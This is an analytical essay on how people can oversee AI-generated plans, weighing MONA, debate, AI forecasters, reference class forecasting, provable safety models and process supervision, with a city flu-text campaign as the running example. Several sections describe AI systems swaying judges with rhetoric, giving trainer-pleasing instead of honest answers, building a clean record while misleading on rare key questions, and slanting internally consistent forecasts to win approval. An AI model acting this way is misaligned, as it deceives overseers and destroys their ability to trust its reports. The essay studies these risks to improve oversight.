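Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be, to be the right choice in many cases. The judge of a debate about a plan is left to make the same prediction.

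### Which lesson applies to a plan?

In a direct reply to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues say that it deals with single-step hacks, such as flattering a user, which MONA can't prevent. They also prove that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. They would handle this by combining MONA with other methods, such as scalable oversight, and they consider that combination safer than hindsight feedback for systems more capable than people.

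For plans, that answer is partly circular. Debate is itself a scalable oversight method, and if a system can influence the judge's forecast, debate won't remove the problem that MONA leaves to scalable oversight.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they used different measures of success, and hindsight helps when the measured outcome is the one people care about. In the shop, the outcome was what the customer wanted, so showing it to raters exposed the chatbot's lies. In the loan experiment, the outcome data rewarded discrimination, so a simulation using them taught the model to discriminate.

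The city could easily measure the wrong outcome. Suppose an AI system first chooses which records the health department will use to count flu shots and then writes the texts. A system rewarded for the final count would learn to choose the records of the department's own clinics, because reminders raise that number most, as they did at UCLA Health. Under MONA, the reward for choosing the records would depend only on what the overseer thought of that choice at the time. But if the overseer was too optimistic about texts, the system would learn the same optimism, which an accurate count in January would have corrected.

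MONA also has a drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Rewarding a surprising move that wins is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. In a city's health policy, a surprising step that leads to good numbers may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the numbers, and people may be unable to tell which.

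A system trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer, though. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action correctly reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, the system will do at least as well as the expert. The system always picks the action with the best prospects, while the expert may habitually choose a decent one. The proof requires accurate forecasts of what follows each action, which are hard to get for a plan. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

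### How easily can a system sway a judge?

Foresight feedback works only if it is hard to change a judge's mind without good reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people, who each read one debate between two AI systems about a detective story. One system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or stressing a favourable first impression. The tricks shifted verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

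The estimate may overstate the effect of a typical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had moved at least one of six AI judges. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the study doesn't show whether training would produce them. Training probably would if the tricks worked, since it rewards any tactic that wins debates.

Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick. Those judges were less likely to favor that side (48%, compared with 63% for the rest).

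Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges sided with the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker accused the culprit and 59% of the time when it accused the innocent suspect, which suggests that the verdicts had little to do with who was guilty. But each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout, so some of this could come from the stories themselves.

Debate did better than this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where debates about scientific questions made people more accurate. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one answer whether or not it was true, did not improve (51% right before, 49% after). A rater who hears only from the system that made the plan is in a similar position. The improvement seems to have come from having an opposing debater. Combining several people's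 verdicts by vote raised accuracy after a debate to 62.5%, or 65% if confident votes counted for more.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Developers who train a model to stand in for human judges would have to check that debate helps the model too.

All these questions had known answers, which limits what they show about forecasts. A detective story contains clues that fit the culprit better than the innocent suspect, so the honest debater can cite them. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. In a dispute about the city's texts, the debaters can cite only past trials, which may not apply.

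Confidence may also be less useful for forecasts. In the study of scientific questions, judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But among DellaVigna and Vivalt's forecasters, higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy, so giving confident votes more weight could make a panel's forecast worse.

Judges are probably at least as easy to sway about a forecast as about a crime, but neither experiment tested this. Even a shift of 8.6 points would be about fifty times the error that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 debate protocol tolerates on the simplest questions.

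### Conversations that change minds

An AI system can also change people's minds on questions closer to a plan, such as policy proposals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy proposals with a human or an AI persuader and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a neutral chat, elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points toward the proposal, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

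Agreement with a policy mixes values with beliefs about what the policy will do, so the study doesn't show how far the AI systems moved people's forecasts. It does suggest that they moved opinions by making many checkable claims. An AI system made about 37 such claims per conversation, and across the groups in the study, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader made things up, since the share of false claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that it had lied. A system rewarded by such listeners would learn to make many claims and would gain little by checking them.

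The effect extended to donations in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for elections, but it doesn't help with training, because a rater gives the reward within minutes of reading the argument.

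These conversations had no opponent to contradict the persuader. Debate adds one, and its limits on how much each side can write may help. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. Those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so a length limit would reduce the problem but not solve it.

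## Can AI forecasters make the smallest judgments instead?

If people expect too much of plans, and a persuasive system can make them expect even more, a supervisor might do better to leave the forecasts to an AI system. The judge would still split the city's plan and check its records, but the AI system would estimate how patients will respond to the texts.

### Level with the best people

By late 2026, AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on the questions that forecasting tournaments ask. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares them with superforecasters. It needs a steady supply of new questions because, as *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) explains, later models have training data from after the old ones resolved. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters,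 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best, from Cassi AI, writes subquestions, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

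The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots at the same time. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots.

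| Season | Bot team's score (0 is a tie, negative means the professionals won) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) calculates that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 93% of the time. Individual professionals still have a slight edge. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

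### Forecasting what an action will do

Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, but the city needs to know what its texts will cause. In November 2026 the economist Eva Vivalt published a test of AI models on this kind of question, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials, and compared the models' forecasts with results that came out after each model's training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers.

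The table gives the average squared error on those papers. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome varies between people.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

The models' result is impressive, because the behavioural scientists who forecast the effects of nudges did worse than a forecast of zero. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the trials were different and Vivalt didn't collect human forecasts. The models also estimated their uncertainty well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider.

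For the city, the errors are still large. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. If about 30% of patients get a flu shot, one SD is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 46 percentage points, so the median error is 2.4 points, which is more than the effect of the Walmart texts. The model's errors on reminder texts may be smaller, since the median includes interventions with much larger effects, but the study doesn't show that the model can tell a two-point gain from no gain.

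Older studies did compare models with people. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results of a large experiment, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which was at least as good as human forecasts. Like people, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects.

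These models did worse on questions that depend on local circumstances. The models in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments, but had trouble with those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. According to *The AI interviewer*, another team used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that change with the circumstances. A judge who wants to apply a result from Walmart in another city needs to know about interactions.

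Skill at one kind of prediction may not carry over to another, even within a single experiment. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models play the participants in a climate experiment covering 62 countries. The simulated answers were nearly as close to people's real answers as a standard regression's predictions were. But the models' estimates of the climate messages' effects were off by about nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with about four for the regression. Li and Ji then chose the prompt whose answers best matched those of individual people, which made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

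The errors were largest for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in the models' answers. The models seem to have inferred people's behaviour partly from their attitudes. Newer models may no longer make this mistake, but a supervisor who had checked only the simulated answers would not have noticed it.

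### How tests can flatter a forecaster

Researchers sometimes test AI systems on events that are already over, so the system may find the answer while searching for news. In one such test, an AI system scored 0.108 and superforecasters 0.111. Its developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results leaked information from after the forecast date. If the leaks were spread at random and the system read 20 results for each question, 28% of the questions would have had at least one leak. Knowing the answers to 3% of the questions would be enough to explain the AI system's lead.

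Models can also remember answers from training. Vivalt searched for talks, abstracts and news reports that might have revealed a trial's results early, and asked the models whether they recognised any results. They recognised none in her final sample but some from papers she had excluded, so the screening was necessary. Her models still beat the benchmarks even when she dropped up to half of the sample, starting with the papers they had forecast best.

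ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price along with each market question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on forecasting, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore depends partly on staying close to the market price, and the city has no such price for its flu texts.

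Most of this evidence is about the near future. All of Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months, and ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it enters. People's forecasts become less accurate as they look several years ahead, and current AI systems are too new to have a record over such periods.

A plan also raises conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

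An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead. When the health department sent texts mostly in bad flu seasons, the texts seemed to increase hospital admissions. AI systems can avoid this problem more easily than people because they can quickly make a separate forecast for every combination of circumstances. Here, a forecaster would predict 950 admissions with texts and 1,000 without them in a bad season, and 380 and 400 in a mild one. Since both seasons are equally likely, the averages are 665 and 700, correctly showing that the texts prevent 35 admissions. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but would only make a model cost more to run. The method works only if the list includes the circumstances that matter.

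Alexander knows of one company that does something like this but no studies of how well it works. The Institute plans to test AI systems on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

### Trusting a record

If the judge defers to one of these systems, the leaf changes from "patients here will respond as the Walmart patients did" to "this forecaster has been reliable on questions like this one". A person can judge the second claim more easily because the evidence already exists. The judge doesn't need to know any epidemiology to count how many of the events the system gave a 70% chance actually happened, and a debater can dispute the count.

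Most of the doubt is now about the words "like this one". The judge had the same trouble with the word "here" when relying on the Walmart trial. Even a long and excellent record may not cover a new kind of question. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, for example, and according to Alexander the best AI forecasters make the same mistake every year. In the summer of 2026 both groups gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and it had solved one by the end of November. A 5% chance does sometimes come up, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that their skill on elections and wars didn't carry over to AI.

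Choosing plans by their forecasts also makes the forecaster's record less relevant. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 versions of the city's text, each of which would raise uptake by exactly one point. The forecaster's estimates are right on average, with random errors of about half a point. The system will propose the version with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 2.25 points. The forecaster's record on ordinary messages would show no bias, but nearly every message the judges approved would raise uptake by less than forecast. The judges need its record on plans chosen for their high forecasts.

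A forecaster that deliberately misleads people on a few questions is harder to catch. Suppose developers check 10,000 forecasts, then rely on 100,000 more, and the system gives a disastrously wrong answer to one question in 100,000, at random. It has a 90% chance of getting through the check without such an answer, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. If the system can recognise the questions that matter, it can build up an excellent record without relying on luck, by answering everything else accurately.

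### Answers that satisfy the trainer

A system could become misleading in this way without anyone intending it. Christiano, who proposed amplification, describes two policies that a model might learn when people train it to answer questions. It might learn the honest policy, which is to report what it expects, or what he calls the *instrumental policy*, which is to work out which answer the trainer will rate highest.

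If the trainer will check the answer, the best-rated answer is the true one, so the two policies agree. They can differ when nobody can check. Suppose a city has decided against the flu texts, and the trainer asks whether they would have worked. The honest policy answers that there was a 30% chance, but the raters are convinced that it was 70%. The instrumental policy answers 70% and gets a better rating. When the raters believe the truth, the two policies get the same rating, so the instrumental policy does at least as well on every question. A track record can't distinguish them, because it includes only questions that someone could check.

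Training might still favour honesty. Christiano notes that the instrumental policy has to find the truth and then decide what to say, so training that rewarded quick answers might discourage it. Weaker models might also learn to be honest before they understand their trainers well enough to do anything else, and developers could then use them to check their successors. But Christiano doesn't know how to exploit the first idea and considers the second brittle. The honest policy may also be harder to learn, because it has to put what the model knows into words people understand, while the instrumental policy only has to replace one question with another.

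### Forecasts that don't add up

One remedy is to ask related questions and check that the answers fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the event that 30,000 of the city's patients get a shot by 31 December:

- 60% if the city sends the texts
- 50% if it doesn't
- 70% overall

It also gives a 90% chance that the city will send them. The overall figure should then be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 59%, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. If the forecaster had to bet at its own odds, it would lose money whatever happened. A bettor could sell it, for 70 cents, a contract that pays $1 if 30,000 patients get a shot. She could then buy two contracts from it that pay $1 for the same result, one only if the city sends the texts (54 cents) and the other only if it doesn't (5 cents). If 30,000 patients get a shot, one of her two contracts pays the $1 she owes on the one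 she sold. If they don't, no contract pays. She keeps 11 cents in both cases.

This check would catch a careless forecaster, but a capable one could mislead the judge without contradicting itself. In the table, one forecaster slants its forecasts to get the city to send the texts.

| Forecast | Honest | Slanted | Can anyone score it if the texts go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city sends the texts | 90% | 90% | Yes |
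| 30,000 shots if it does | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| 30,000 shots if it doesn't | 50% | 20% | No |
| 30,000 shots overall | 59% | 56% | Yes |

Both columns add up. The honest forecaster thinks the texts raise the chance of success by 10 points, and the slanted one claims they raise it by 40. If the judge believes the slanted forecast and approves the plan, the false 20% never gets scored, just as the expert's lie about wind energy never did in the decision market. The lie otherwise affects only the overall figure, where being three points off adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier penalty.

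### Asking several forecasters

A supervisor could instead ask several AI systems and compare their answers. Averaging the answers of a few good systems helps a little. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weak forecasters makes the result worse. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

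How much averaging helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. If each of *n* forecasters is typically off by *s*, and their errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is typically off by

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If ten forecasters are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 9 points, which is little better than a single forecaster. The correlation could easily be high for AI systems because they learn from much the same text.

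Disagreement between systems is still a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Christiano considers training two models to give matching accounts without communicating, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest thing to agree on. He thinks this is unlikely to work. If the same sort of people rated both models, the answer those people find believable would be just as easy to agree on.

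### Judging the assumptions instead

Christiano's more ambitious proposal, *learning the prior*, is meant to draw on far more past cases than a person could study while leaving the reasoning about new cases to people. Developers search for a written note of background assumptions that helps people forecast well, instead of training a model to forecast directly.

1. A person reads a candidate note, such as a few pages of estimates and rules of thumb, and judges how plausible it is.
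2. For each past question, a person takes the note as given and forecasts the answer. Nobody has to study more than one case at a time.
3. Developers look for the note *Z* with the highest value of

 log Prior(*Z*) + sum of log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) over the past questions

 where Prior(*Z*) is the plausibility from step 1 and P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability that a person with the note gave to the true answer *y* to question *x*.
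4. People use the best note to forecast some of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

Suppose there are two candidate notes about reminder texts. Note A is the assumption that texts usually raise uptake by about two points. Note B is the assumption that they do so only when they direct people to a particular appointment or pharmacy. People find A more plausible. They are asked whether the texts in four earlier campaigns raised uptake by more than one point, and the table gives the probability they assign to what happened.

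| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility at the start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Walmart (yes) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Patients with an appointment within three days (yes) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| UCLA Health (no) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rhode Island (no) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All five multiplied | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the probabilities ranks the notes in the same order as adding their logarithms. Note B's product is about five times as large, despite its poor start. A person using Note B to forecast the effect of the city's texts would check whether they name a pharmacy, which anyone can do by reading them.

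This gives the judge much better questions. People can argue about whether a note is plausible, and the old cases test how well they reason from it. The instrumental policy also has less opportunity, because the model has to predict what a person would conclude, and developers can check that prediction by asking a person.

The note can still be wrong. Brown University researchers think bad timing explains the Rhode Island failure. A third note based on that view might fit the four campaigns as well as Note B does but give a different forecast for the city. With so few cases, people would have to choose between the two notes by which one they found more plausible.

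A note of a few pages would also be far too short to match a model that has learned from billions of examples. Christiano therefore imagines a note as long as a library, which nobody reads in full. One model would supply any passage on request, and other models would debate what the library implies about a given question. He expects the note would have to be about as large as the neural network it replaces, and he is unsure what it would look like or whether people could use it. Debate would then have to work before anyone could use the note to improve the forecasts that debates depend on.

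Checking a random sample of the model's forecasts against people's also shows only that the model is right on average, so the check could miss a rare disastrous answer. If a step in a plan is unlike any past case, the forecast depends on how people extend the note to something it doesn't cover, which the old questions can't test.

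## Can a plan be restricted so that people can predict its steps?

A supervisor could reject any plan that contains a step unlike past cases. The judge could then look up how often similar steps have worked, instead of guessing how people will react to something new.

People often neglect such records even when they know them. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert, when then asked about similar teams, recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

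Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky recommended starting from the results of similar cases. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned their advice into a method called reference class forecasting:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how the results in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

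For example, 80% of 172 past road projects ran over budget by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would therefore add 32% to the first estimate.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Add for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Add for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

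In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied these figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected a basic cost of £255 million and had added 25% for risks and optimism. Ove Arup calculated that they needed to add 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. The judge only had to accept that the tram line belonged with the other rail projects. The added percentage then came from records and arithmetic, so nobody had to predict which contractor would be late.

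The method seems to have worked in Britain. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* compares 107 major projects and puts the average overrun at 38% before the UK introduced the method and 5% afterwards. Part of the fall may come from larger budgets, since a project that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million but less than 5% over a budget of £132 million. That would still satisfy a judge who wants accurate forecasts, but it doesn't mean that anyone built more cheaply. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* has since used much more data to revise the percentages added to cost estimates.

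Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results, with exceptions. Themsen followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and concluded that reference class forecasting did not improve its cost estimates. Jenkins and colleagues studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and would not have improved the overall results. A supervisor who approves only steps with good records should expect to reject some good plans too.

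### Which past cases count?

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that the method assumes a new project will do no better and no worse than similar past ones. The forecast therefore depends on which projects count as similar.

This matters for the city's flu texts. Eight American trials of vaccine reminder texts, including those at Walmart, CVS and UCLA Health, found the following gains in percentage points.

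| Reference class | Gains in the trials | Middle value | Extra shots if the city texts 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine | 0.1, 1.8, 2.0, 2.5 | 1.9 | 1,900 |
| COVID vaccine | 0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.6 | 600 |
| Both | All eight | 1.05 | 1,050 |

The trials also differ in whom they texted and which shots they counted, so grouping them differently would give other answers. Alice would argue for the first row, since the city is offering flu shots. Bob could reply that people's response to reminders depends more on how many messages they already get than on the disease. The judge can check every number in the table but has no record that shows which row to use.

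A narrower class isn't always better. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects in which Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. Cantarelli and colleagues also mention that a project's sponsors can quote a low first estimate because they know that a standard percentage will be added. An AI system that wanted its plan approved could similarly describe the plan to fit a favourable class.

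Some plans don't closely resemble any class of past projects. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan recommend comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The judge then has to compare how novel the projects are, which is hardly easier than making the forecast.

Even a large class of past projects can be a poor guide to a new one. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project and finds that information technology is the only one whose cost overruns have an infinite average in the best-fitting statistical model. In such a class, at least one in ten of the overruns above any high threshold is at least ten times that threshold. One new overrun can therefore exceed all the earlier ones combined, and the average never settles however many projects the forecaster collects.

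### Proving that a plan is safe

Familiar steps can also combine into something unfamiliar. Many organisations have sent reminder texts, and pharmacies restock all the time. But if the city texts all 100,000 patients on the same morning, the pharmacies may run out of vaccine. An engineer would look for problems like this with a model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI developers to do the same with mathematical rigour. Their approach has three components:

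- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Suppose the city's pharmacies receive 4,000 doses every Monday, and 3,000 patients a week come for a shot without any reminder. The model also includes the assumption that a text brings in at most 5% of its recipients that week, on top of those who would have come anyway. The specification is that no patient finds the vaccine out of stock. An AI system proposes texting 10,000 patients a week for ten weeks. The texts bring in at most 500 extra patients a week, so the pharmacies need at most 3,500 doses a week and never run out, and a computer can check this proof completely.

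But the proof is about the model, and the judge still has to decide whether the model is accurate.

| Assumption in the model | What the judge can go by |
|---|---|
| 4,000 doses arrive every Monday | The delivery records |
| 3,000 patients a week come without a reminder | The numbers from past autumns |
| A text brings in at most 5% of recipients that week | Only a forecast of how patients will respond |

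The 5% looks generous, because the Walmart texts raised uptake by only two percentage points over three months. But the COVID texts at UCLA Health mostly changed when people got their shots, and a change in timing could cause a rush. About 3,000 of each week's 10,000 recipients will get a shot this autumn anyway. If a text makes half of those 3,000 come that week, 1,200 more patients than usual will arrive, and the pharmacies will need 4,200 doses.

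The proof does make the forecast easier. The pharmacies have 1,000 doses to spare each week, so the judge only has to be confident that fewer than 10% of recipients will turn up early.

The city could also change the plan so that it doesn't need a forecast of the response. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the model instead allow for a range of behaviour, and that the proof cover every possibility in that range. If the city texts only 1,000 patients a week, the pharmacies will have enough vaccine even if every recipient comes at once. But texting everyone on the list would then take almost two years. The proof also doesn't show whether the texts will get more people vaccinated, which is the city's reason for sending them.

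Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how far to trust a proof when the model may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 2% chance of failure each week, the city can be at least 82% sure that its ten-week plan is safe. Someone has to supply the 2%, which is another forecast.

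The value of a proof therefore depends on the quality of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3 it describes causes and effects, and human experts have audited all of it. At level 4 it comes with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. A single system can use models of different levels, with a strong model of its own machinery and a weaker one of its dealings with people.

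They have three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI system that could carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, which suggests that good enough models are possible. Third, every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. The second answer shows that an AI system might have an accurate model, but not that people could tell whether it was accurate. The third is more persuasive, and explicit assumptions would help Bob in a debate, because he can attack an assumption more easily if Alice has written it down.

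### What Britain's programme does now

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this approach, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, but it has since changed direction twice.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI systems that would write the models and proofs. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary AI models to gain these abilities soon without special funding. ARIA later dropped a planned round of grants for systems that control physical processes and now spends £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

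ARIA attributes both changes to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty in modelling the world. But the second change favours fields where a model is easier to get right. Processors, for example, are easier to model than patients because they are built to follow a specification. In an earlier American programme, software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood testers' attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

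Nora Ammann took over as director and set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people's trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to audit carefully. She also wants software that compares what happens while a system is running with what the model predicted. The city could use such a check to stop sending texts if too many patients came in the first week, but it wouldn't help with an action that does all its damage at once.

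Ammann hopes to extend the tools to scientific models, including models of epidemics. She suggests that researchers in those fields may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model can still give the wrong forecast, so a judge who relied on one for the flu texts would have to decide separately whether to believe it.

### Judging the method instead of the result

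Another way to avoid the forecast is to ask whether a plan came from a good method. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes, which means rewarding a system for how well its answers work in practice, from supervising process, which means checking that each part of its work is the right thing to do. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan well, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

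Ought sees two advantages in supervising process. It works for questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as a vaccine's effects over several decades, and it gives a system no outcome measure to manipulate.

Under outcome supervision, developers would use a company's later profits to train a system that advises it. Under process supervision, they would train the system to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, with AI tools to help the supervisor evaluate each one. But to judge that a product launch looks good, the supervisor has to forecast that customers will buy the product. This is foresight feedback, as in MONA, and has the same weakness.

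Splitting the method into smaller steps makes some of the steps easier to judge. Ought describes how someone might decide whether to take iron supplements. The person searches for studies, drops those with serious flaws, keeps those whose participants were similar enough, and combines the results. For the city's texts, a judge could check the search and discard a badly run trial without forecasting anything. But the judge would still have to decide whether the Walmart patients were similar enough to the city's, which is the question they could not settle in the first place.

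A method can also look sound and still give bad forecasts, as NASA's did for the Space Shuttle, so a supervisor should know how often a method has been right. For the flu texts, a person could apply the method to old campaigns, using only what was known before each one began, and compare its forecasts with the results. The supervisor would again be judging by outcomes, but a system can't manipulate the result of a campaign that is already over.

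Ought itself expects developers to be tempted away from process supervision, because they can almost always improve a system's score on a measure by training all its parts together on it. The parts then stop doing separate jobs that a person could check.

### Separate planners and assessors

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would divide the work differently. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, compares two ways of using powerful AI. In one, a single system chooses its own plans and carries them out. In the other, which he calls an open agency, different systems have different jobs:

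1. Some AI systems generate a variety of plans in response to a request.
2. Other systems compare and criticise the plans.
3. People choose a plan, with the help of those assessments.
4. Further systems carry out limited tasks, each with a budget and a deadline.
5. Independent systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan.

In the flu campaign, one system might propose texts, free rides and longer clinic hours, and another would estimate how many extra shots each would produce. The health department would then choose the forecast results it preferred. Drexler does not say how anyone would know that the forecasts were good, so the department would again have to rely on the AI forecasters' records.

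The separation has an advantage over debate because developers can train an assessing system for accuracy alone, and unlike Alice, it isn't rewarded when a particular plan wins. Choosing plans by their forecasts would still favour those whose value was overestimated.

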